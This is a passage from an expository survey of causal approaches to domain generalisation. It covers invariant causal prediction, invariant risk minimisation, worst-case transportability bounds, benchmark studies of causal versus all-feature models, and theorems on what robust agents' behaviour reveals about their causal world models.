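The effect predicts the outcome well because the outcome produces it in the same way in every setting. In other cases, predicting from the causes is much safer. Javidian (2026), in *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation*, simulated a target in which many non-causal features had the opposite relation to the outcome from that in the source. A model restricted to the causes explained 82% of the variation in the target's outcome, while a model with access to every feature did far worse than guessing the average.

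Hidden common causes can rule out every useful feature. In an example from Subbaswamy and colleagues, a model diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the records omit, causes cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers have a higher risk of heart disease. Hospitals differ in their prescribing, so S points to aspirin.

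Researchers can ignore differences in who takes a treatment when they transport its effect, but such a difference matters for this predictor. Aspirin is a collider on the path S → aspirin ← smoking → cancer, and chest pain is downstream of aspirin. Using either as a feature opens the path, so the only invariant feature set is the empty one. A model limited to that set could only give every patient the same risk.

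Subbaswamy and colleagues' solution, graph surgery, brings back the do operator. The model predicts as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use to its actual value, which removes the arrows into aspirin:

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

The symbol ∝ means that researchers calculate the right-hand side for cancer and for no cancer, then rescale the two values to add up to 1.

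Suppose half of all patients smoke, and lung cancer affects 20% of smokers and no non-smokers. Among patients on aspirin, 40% of those with cancer and 10% of those without it have chest pain. If the source hospital prescribes aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, 43% of its aspirin users with chest pain have cancer. At a hospital that prescribes it to 20% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers, the figure is 14%. Graph surgery gives 31% for both hospitals. That estimate is more informative than the overall cancer rate of 10%, but it is exactly right only where doctors ignore smoking when they prescribe aspirin.

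### Invariant causal prediction

Researchers without a diagram can look for invariant features by comparing several sources. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed a method that assumes the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way, and with the same random noise, in every source. One version has three steps:

1. For every subset of the features, fit a model to the pooled data that predicts the outcome from that subset.
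2. Test whether the model's errors have the same mean and variance in every source, and reject the subset if they don't.
3. Keep only the features that belong to every subset that passed.

The full set of direct causes is invariant by assumption, so a valid test at the 5% level rejects it at most 5% of the time. When this set passes, the final answer can contain only its members. So there is at least a 95% chance that every feature in the answer is a direct cause.

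Suppose two source hospitals differ in their patients' sun exposure and in how sign A appears. With enough data, every subset of features that omits sun exposure or includes sign A fails. The subsets that pass are sun exposure alone, sun exposure with genetic predisposition, sun exposure with sign B, and all three together. The method returns sun exposure, the only feature these subsets share. It can't identify genetic predisposition as a cause unless the sources differ in that too. With only one source there is nothing to compare, so even the empty set passes and the method returns no features.

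Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene-deletion experiments. The activity of one gene varied more in the experimental samples than in ordinary ones, so the empty set failed the test. After accounting for a second gene's activity, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of sample.

This caution is useful for finding causes but makes predictions worse. Kostin and colleagues write that in practice the method often returns an empty set or one that leaves out most of the causes. In the skin-cancer example, it also discards sign B, which is stable and informative, because sign B isn't a cause. Using a subset just because it passed the test is risky too. If sign A happened to look the same in both source hospitals, a model that used it would pass and then fail in the target. The number of subsets also doubles with each extra feature, so 20 features give more than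 a million.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing subsets of features makes little sense for photographs, because no single pixel causes cancer. Butler and colleagues say clinicians often mark suspicious areas of skin before photographing them. A model may learn to associate the marks with cancer, then fail at a hospital where doctors mark the skin differently.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning the features and the prediction together. Its example is a model that recognises cows by the green pastures behind them and fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one set of pictures stand in pastures and 90% in another, the difference suggests that the background is unreliable for recognising cows.

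Their model has two parts. Φ turns a picture into features, and w turns the features into a prediction. With R_e for the average error in source e, invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, solves

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, where w must be the best possible final step for Φ in every source.

If Φ included the doctors' marks, the best w would differ between hospitals that mark differently, which would violate the condition. Constant features would satisfy the condition but predict nothing, so the formula also includes the total error.

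The exact problem is very hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

Φ now produces the prediction itself, and w is a single number that multiplies it. If scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error in some source, the slope is not zero and the penalty grows. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

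This simplification can defeat the purpose. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, studied outcomes with two yes-or-no features, one stable and one unstable. When the stable feature matched the outcome 75% of the time and the unstable one matched it 90% and 80% of the time in the two sources, the practical version correctly used only the stable feature. They then made the stable feature match 90% of the time and the unstable one 80% and 75%. In a new setting where the unstable feature matched only 10% of the time, the errors (half the mean squared error) were:

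| Method | Error in the new setting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the pooled sources | 0.28 |
| IRM with the exact condition | 0.18 |
| IRM with the practical penalty | 0.38 |

The practical version did worse than ordinary training because a model that relies on the unstable feature can still have a slope of zero in every source. Kamath and colleagues prove that this can happen even with unlimited data from infinitely many sources.

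The exact condition also has limits. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove that in a linear model, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more sources than unstable features, and otherwise relies on unstable ones. A photograph may have thousands of unstable features, and researchers may have data from only a dozen hospitals. For non-linear models, they show that a predictor can nearly satisfy the IRM objective and match the invariant predictor in the sources, yet behave like an ordinarily trained predictor in settings far from them.

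### Bounding the worst case

When the source data and the diagram don't determine how well a model will do in the target, researchers can still put a bound on how badly it might do. Jalaldoust and colleagues call this partial transportability. They consider every possible target that is consistent with the source data and shares with the sources every mechanism that S doesn't point to. The bound is the largest error the model makes in any of these targets.

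A rule that diagnoses cancer whenever sign A is present is wrong for 10% of source patients and 14% of target patients. Because S points to sign A, the diagram also allows a target population in which every healthy person has the sign and no sick person does, so the upper bound on the rule's error rate is 100%. The same rule with sign B is wrong for 6.5% of source patients. If the diagram is right that nothing else differs between the populations, the upper bound for sign B is also 6.5%.

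Jalaldoust and colleagues also search for the model with the lowest bound. Their algorithm trains a model, finds the target where it does worst, and simulates data from that target. It then retrains the model to do well on all the targets simulated so far, and repeats these steps until the worst case stops getting worse. In their simulated example, the model that used the unstable feature had a bound of about 90%. The algorithm chose the model based on one effect of the outcome, which had a bound of about 5%. These guarantees hold only if the diagram is correct. A model built for the worst case may also be more conservative than necessary in the target where doctors use it.

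*Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) extends this approach to cases where a hidden factor influences both the features and the outcome. In its example, a model predicts how people answer moral questions, such as whether to test an intelligence drug on a volunteer who might suffer permanent brain damage. People's values influence both which questions they answer and how they answer them.

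Suppose 90% of people who judge actions by their consequences would test the drug, compared with 20% of everyone else. If the first group makes up 70% of respondents in the source and 30% in the target, then 69% of respondents in the source and 41% in the target would test it. People with the same values answer alike in both places, but you can't tell from the question's wording which group a respondent belongs to, so there may be no invariant feature set.

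The source data show only the 69%, and would look the same if 98% of one half of the respondents and 40% of the other half were in favour. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim therefore assume that a pretrained model's representation of each question captures, in a simple mathematical form, both who tends to answer it and what such people say. This assumption narrows the range of possible targets, and they train the predictor to do as well as possible in the worst of them.

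## Whether causal knowledge helps learning systems in new domains

A model that relies only on an invariant feature set should give correct risks in a new setting, as the skin-cancer example showed. But when researchers tested models that used only causal features on real data, ordinary models that used every available feature did at least as well. A theorem published in 2024 seems to conflict with this finding, because it implies that a system can perform well under every possible change to its environment only if it has learned a causal model of that environment.

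### Benchmarks with unseen domains

Machine-learning researchers call each setting a domain. In a domain-generalisation benchmark, they train a model on data from some domains, such as several hospitals, and measure its accuracy in another domain left out of training.

In 2021 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz published an influential comparison of many methods designed for new domains, including invariant risk minimisation. They tested the methods under the same conditions on DomainBed, a suite of image datasets. None consistently beat empirical risk minimisation, the ordinary practice of minimising average error on the pooled source data. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim attribute this partly to a mismatch between the structure these methods assume and what real problems require.

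An algorithm can also fail because it doesn't find the causes. Nastl and Hardt avoided this problem in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) by selecting the causes themselves instead of relying on an algorithm to find them.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, such as predicting whether a person has diabetes or whether a patient will die in hospital. For each task they consulted published research and sorted the features into groups:

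- Causal features almost certainly influence the outcome, and the outcome is unlikely to influence them.
- Arguably causal features include all of these, plus any others that plausibly influence the outcome, even if the outcome may also influence them.
- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

In the diabetes task, the domains are racial groups. The causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because diabetes and its treatment also change people's weight and habits. Hypertension and heart disease are anti-causal.

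| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | None |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | None |

Nastl and Hardt trained a range of standard models on each group of features, tuned them using only source data, and measured their accuracy in the source domain and the new domain. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate in both domains, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came second, and models with only the causal features came last.

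In seven tasks, the causal models lost significantly more accuracy than the models with all the features when moved to a new domain. They lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Changes in the inputs can't affect the predictions of a model that ignores them, so its small loss of accuracy isn't evidence that it has learned anything stable.

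In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. This was surprising because models using the anti-causal features alone did no better in the source domain than predicting the more common outcome, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

Algorithms designed to exploit causal structure didn't help either. Eight tasks had enough source domains for invariant risk minimisation and similar methods, and none of these methods improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified a cause in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it. Another algorithm classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more likely a result.

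Some of the labels are probably wrong, so Nastl and Hardt checked how much this mattered. They removed causal features one at a time, added other features one at a time to the arguably causal ones, and tried 500 random subsets of features in each task. The answer changed in only one task, predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. Some subsets beat the full set there, and all of them left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so this exception doesn't favour causal features.

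Nastl and Hardt stress that their results don't contradict the theory. The theory guarantees that a model based on the causes has the smallest worst-case error when the features can change by any amount, provided that the data include every direct cause and these causes act in the same way everywhere. Even then, another model may have a much smaller error in a domain where the features have changed only a little.

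They also suggest why using all the features works. If the domains differ only by covariate shift, the best prediction for each combination of features is the same in every domain, so a model that comes close to it in the source domain will also do well in the others. Adding features can make the covariate shift assumption more plausible, as infection history did in the dengue example.

### Were the tasks a fair test?

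Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object to both the causal labels and the tasks. In the three datasets with the largest performance gaps between causal and all-feature models (income, public health insurance and voting), many of the features labelled causal had an unstable relation to the outcome. Place of birth and race, for example, showed a large conditional shift in the income data. Many of the other features hardly shifted, so it isn't surprising that models that also used them did better.

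Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or unmeasured confounders distort the relation between the causes and the outcome. The causes may also act differently in different places. Being born abroad, for example, may affect income more in one state than in another. Nastl and Hardt similarly note that smaller classes helped pupils in Tennessee much more than in California. If effects differ in this way, S would point to the outcome in a selection diagram, and even a perfect list of causes would not be an invariant feature set.

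Machlanski and colleagues also fault the study for including features without first checking that they were stable. But that check requires outcomes from the new domain, which someone using the model there would not have. If causal knowledge is useful only after such a check, its usefulness is seriously limited.

Their other objection is that the shifts were too small. They simulate an outcome

y = a x + s b r + noise,

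where x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, and s is 1 in the source. If s stays at 1 in the target, a model that uses all the features wins. If s changes to −1, the causal model wins.

We can work out when each model predicts better in a simple case. Let r be a single feature unrelated to x, let b be 1, and let r and the noise each have a variance of 1. In the target, the mean squared error is 1 + (1 − s)² for the model with both features and 1 + s² for the model with x alone.

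| Value of s in the target | Error using both features | Error using x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

The relation between r and the outcome has to weaken by more than half before it is better to ignore r. (If we read the equation as a causal mechanism, r is itself a cause of y, and one whose effect changes. The simulation therefore compares stable features with unstable ones, not causes with non-causes.)

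Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) conclude in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a benchmark can show whether a method has learned causal features only if spurious correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new domain. On many existing benchmarks, the models that are most accurate in the source domain are also the most accurate in the new one, which suggests that no such reversal has occurred.

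Jalaldoust and Bareinboim report results on both kinds of benchmark. In Colored MNIST, models classify handwritten digits into two groups, and researchers colour the digits so that the colour that predicts one group in the source predicts the other in the target. Six established methods, including ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation, classified only about 10% of the target digits correctly, far worse than guessing. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's own method, designed to guard against the worst plausible target, reached 76%. On PACS and OfficeHome, which contain pictures of objects in different styles, they describe its performance only as competitive.

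A benchmark with a built-in reversal fairly tests whether a method can ignore an unreliable feature, but it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. Nastl and Hardt provide some evidence on that question, because in 16 ordinary datasets about people they found no shift large enough to make the causal features the better choice.

### When researchers know a few outcomes from the target

A hospital that adopts a model can often confirm the diagnoses of a few of its own patients. Kostin and colleagues ask whether causal knowledge helps in this situation. In their setup, researchers have a list of candidate models, each trained on source data with a different set of features, and use n labelled target cases (cases with known outcomes) to choose among them. The answer depends on the margin Δ, the difference in target error between the best candidate and the others.

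They study linear regression and prove results in both directions. Suppose source data are plentiful, the distribution of the features has not changed too drastically, and the best candidate is close to the best possible linear model. Leaving out constants, researchers can then match the best of k candidates if

n ≥ log(k) / Δ,

provided that n also exceeds a minimum that grows with the number of features. For two candidates, they prove that this condition can't be relaxed by more than a constant factor. If n is well below 1/Δ, then for any algorithm there are cases in which it has a substantial chance of an extra error of at least Δ/8. This is true even with unlimited source data.

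Their main illustration turns the skin-cancer diagram into a set of linear equations. The outcome is now a score, y:

- y = genes + sun exposure + noise
- sign A = y + noise, plus an extra t in the target
- sign B = y + noise

Every noise term has a variance of 1. Average levels of the genetic factor and sun exposure also rise by t in the target, but this does not worsen the predictions of a model that includes both.

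Of the models that use all the features, the one that predicts best in the source averages three estimates of y: the sum of the causes, sign A, and sign B. Its mean squared error in the source is 1/3. In the target, sign A is too high by t, so the prediction is too high by t/3 and the error rises to 1/3 + t²/9. A model without sign A has an error of 1/2 for any t, and a model with only the causes has an error of 1.

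| Size of shift, t | Error with all features | Error without sign A | Margin, Δ | 1/Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 18 |
| 1.2 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 150 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.11 | 0.50 | 2.61 | Less than 1 |

The last column gives only a rough scale for the number of labelled patients needed, because it leaves out the constants. When t is 1.2, finding out which model is better would take about 150 labelled patients, but choosing the wrong one adds less than 0.01 to the error. When t is 5, the wrong choice would greatly increase the error, but a handful of labelled patients is enough to avoid it. The choice is difficult when the shift is moderate and very few patients are labelled, because a hospital with only four labelled patients could miss a margin of about a quarter.

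The obvious way to choose is to pick the candidate with the smallest error on the labelled target cases. In general this guarantees success only when the margin is around 1/√n, so a margin of 0.01 could require about 10,000 cases instead of 100. The algorithm that Kostin and colleagues propose does better:

1. Split the labelled target cases in half, and use the first half to train a new model from scratch.
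2. Reject every candidate whose predictions differ too much from the new model's. If none remain, use the new model.
3. Use the second half to combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average, and reject those whose predictions are too far from it.
4. Repeat step 3 until it rejects no more candidates, then use the average. If it would reject them all, use the one closest to the average.

The second step protects against negative transfer, which means doing worse with source data than without it.

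Causal knowledge helps by reducing the number of candidate models. In the example, researchers with no causal knowledge must consider all 16 subsets of the four features. Researchers who know the whole selection diagram need to consider only two models, the one with all four features and the one without sign A. If they don't know the diagram but have two source populations that differ only in the genetic factor, tests of invariance leave eight candidates, all of which include that factor. Invariant causal prediction would keep only the genetic factor, and this model's error grows without limit as sun exposure shifts.

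Kostin and colleagues simulated these three lists with four and with eight labelled patients. When the shift was small, all three did about as well as the source model with all the features. When it was very large, all three reached the error of 1/2, even the list that used no causal knowledge, because a few outcomes from the target were enough to identify the bad candidates. The lists differed mainly at medium shifts with only four labelled patients, where longer lists gave larger errors.

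One of the experiments on real data used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a lamp, polarising filters and sensors, in which researchers know the causal structure and can change individual parts. The task was to predict one sensor's reading after a change that did not occur in the three source domains. The ordinary source model had the largest error, followed by two causal methods that used no target outcomes. The new algorithm had a low error with few labelled cases, and with more it beat the obvious method of choosing.

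In the other main experiment, the researchers predicted the activity of one gene from nine others. The invariance tests rejected every set of genes, probably because of hidden common causes, so the researchers gave the algorithm all 512 subsets instead. A list of every subset contains no causal knowledge, so this experiment tests the algorithm but not whether causal knowledge helps. In the light tunnel experiment, they set the algorithm's cutoffs by a rule of thumb that may not satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the algorithm's good performance there doesn't directly confirm the theorem.

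### A theorem about agents that can handle every shift

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assume that a system already does well in new domains and ask what it must have learned. The system is an agent, meaning anything that makes decisions to achieve a goal. The goal is to maximise expected utility, where utility is a number that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. An agent's regret is the best possible expected utility minus the expected utility of its own choices.

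The theorem requires the following:

- A causal diagram describes the environment and includes all common causes, though the agent need not observe every variable.
- The agent's decision affects its utility but not the environment. This covers ordinary prediction but not, for example, steering a robot.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so no single decision is always right.
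- The agent has low regret after every local intervention, which changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, and after every random mixture of such interventions. The agent is told which change has occurred but gets no chance to retrain.

If the regret is always zero, the agent's choices are enough to identify the complete causal diagram of the variables that influence the utility, including all its probabilities. The only exceptions are environments with finely balanced probabilities, which are mathematically vanishingly rare. If the regret is small, the choices identify an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to the regret.

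The proof works by finding when the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an agent bets each day on whether a lawn is wet, without seeing it, and gets one point when it is right. When someone turns the sprinkler on, the lawn is wet 80% of the time, but we don't know this figure and want to learn it from the agent's bets.

1. Tell the agent that someone will turn the sprinkler on with probability q, and will otherwise dry the lawn completely.
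2. The chance of a wet lawn is then 0.8q, so the best bet is "wet" if 0.8q is above one half and "dry" if it is below.
3. Lower q from 1 until the agent switches from "wet" to "dry". This happens at q = 0.625.
4. Divide one half by 0.625 to get 0.8, the probability of a wet lawn under do(sprinkler on).

We can find the probability under do(sprinkler off) in a similar way. If the two probabilities differ, the sprinkler affects the lawn. Suppose a moisture sensor turns on a light when the lawn is wet. Forcing the light on would not change the agent's switching point, because the light is an effect of the wet lawn, not a cause of it. Richens and Everitt prove that this kind of procedure can recover every arrow and probability among the causes of the utility, including those between variables the agent never sees.

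An agent with some regret gives a less precise answer. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, it may bet either way whenever the chance of a wet lawn is between 45% and 55%. It could therefore switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, and we would infer a probability of between 73% and 89%. Weak causal effects may be too small to detect given this uncertainty. In simulations with 1,000 random environments, Richens and Everitt also found that the recovered models became less accurate as regret increased.

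They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can work out a good decision after any such shift. A causal model is therefore both necessary and sufficient for this kind of robustness. The theorem also implies a limit on what an agent can learn from a single dataset. Records of a disease and a symptom generally aren't enough to determine which causes the other, so no method can learn from them alone how to handle every shift in either variable.

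The theorem shows that the agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that someone could extract one from its choices. It doesn't show that the agent stores the model in any recognisable form or reasons with it. A huge table listing the right decision for every possible shift would also satisfy the theorem. Richens and Everitt do cite some evidence from inside a real system, a language model that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for board positions that could not arise in training.

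### What behaviour in one environment reveals

The proof depends on observing the agent's choices under a huge range of shifts. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can infer from behaviour in just one environment. They assume that the agent maximises its expected utility according to an internal causal model. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the training environment, a condition they call grounding. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results, but not the model.

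In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who all take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure at a healthy level. Which treatment will the AI choose for them?

Among the training patients, 40% already had this blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half. We don't know how the other 60% would respond if a drug set their blood pressure to this level, and they may differ from the first group in hidden ways. In the new setting, treatment 1 could therefore work for anything from 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for anything from 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both fit the training environment perfectly. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0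 for 20%, while in the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. We can't tell which model the AI has learned, so we can't predict which treatment it will choose.

This is the same kind of argument as Bareinboim and Pearl's proofs that some effects can't be transported, except that the unknown model is now the agent's own. The observer can predict the AI's choice when the new setting is close enough to the old one. If 90% of the training patients already had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, treatment 1 would work for at least 90% of patients in the new setting and treatment 0 for at most 55%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. With these success rates, the same is true whenever more than two thirds of the training patients had healthy blood pressure.

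Weaker assumptions give wider bounds. In the original example, treatment 1 could be worse by up to 40 percentage points in the agent's model. If the agent's beliefs about the training environment may be slightly wrong, the figure rises to 55 points. If the agent has instead learned to pursue a stand-in for the patient's health that is favourable in at least 90% of the cases where the patient is healthy, the figure rises to 64 points. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the bounds.

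If the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what the change is, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. Behaviour also can't show whether the agent's model is fair, meaning that a person's expected outcome would be the same if they had belonged to a different group.

### Do these results conflict?

Nastl and Hardt's models did well in new domains without deliberately using causal knowledge, while Richens and Everitt prove that sufficiently robust agents must have learned a causal model. These results are compatible because they concern very different shifts. Nastl and Hardt tested their models on natural differences between groups of people or institutions. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires low regret after every local intervention on every relevant variable, however extreme. The theorem implies that a model that has not learned the causal structure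 will fail under at least one of these interventions, but a benchmark may not include that intervention.

Having a causal model is also different from using only causal features, though the two are easily confused. In the linear skin-cancer example, the lowest possible error in the target is 1/3, so we can calculate how far each approach's error exceeds that minimum.

| Approach | Target error | Excess over the best possible |
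|---|---|---|
| All features, as learned in the source | 0.33 + t²/9 | t²/9 |
| Causes only | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Causes and sign B | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| All features, with t subtracted from sign A | 0.33 | 0 |

Only the last approach has low regret for every value of t, and it uses every feature, including both effects of the disease. It also requires knowing how the change came about. The average of sign A rises by 3t in the target, because the two causes raise the disease score by 2t and the new appearance of the sign adds t. Subtracting all 3t would give an error of 0.33 + 4t²/9, which is worse than subtracting nothing. An agent with the right causal model knows to subtract only t.

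Nastl and Hardt's evidence counts against discarding features just because they aren't causes. It is much weaker evidence about the value of a causal model to an agent that knows what has changed, since their models received no such information. The theorem doesn't show that causal knowledge is worth the effort for a model that will face only mild shifts. Kostin and colleagues' results favour using all the features when shifts are small and leaving out the unstable ones when shifts are large.

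The difference between predicting and deciding explains less of the apparent conflict, because the theorem also covers ordinary prediction. But that difference matters a great deal for how people use a model. A model that predicts diabetes partly from hypertension may stay accurate in every new domain where it is tested. If Nastl and Hardt are right that hypertension is an effect of diabetes, lowering patients' blood pressure would still not prevent diabetes.
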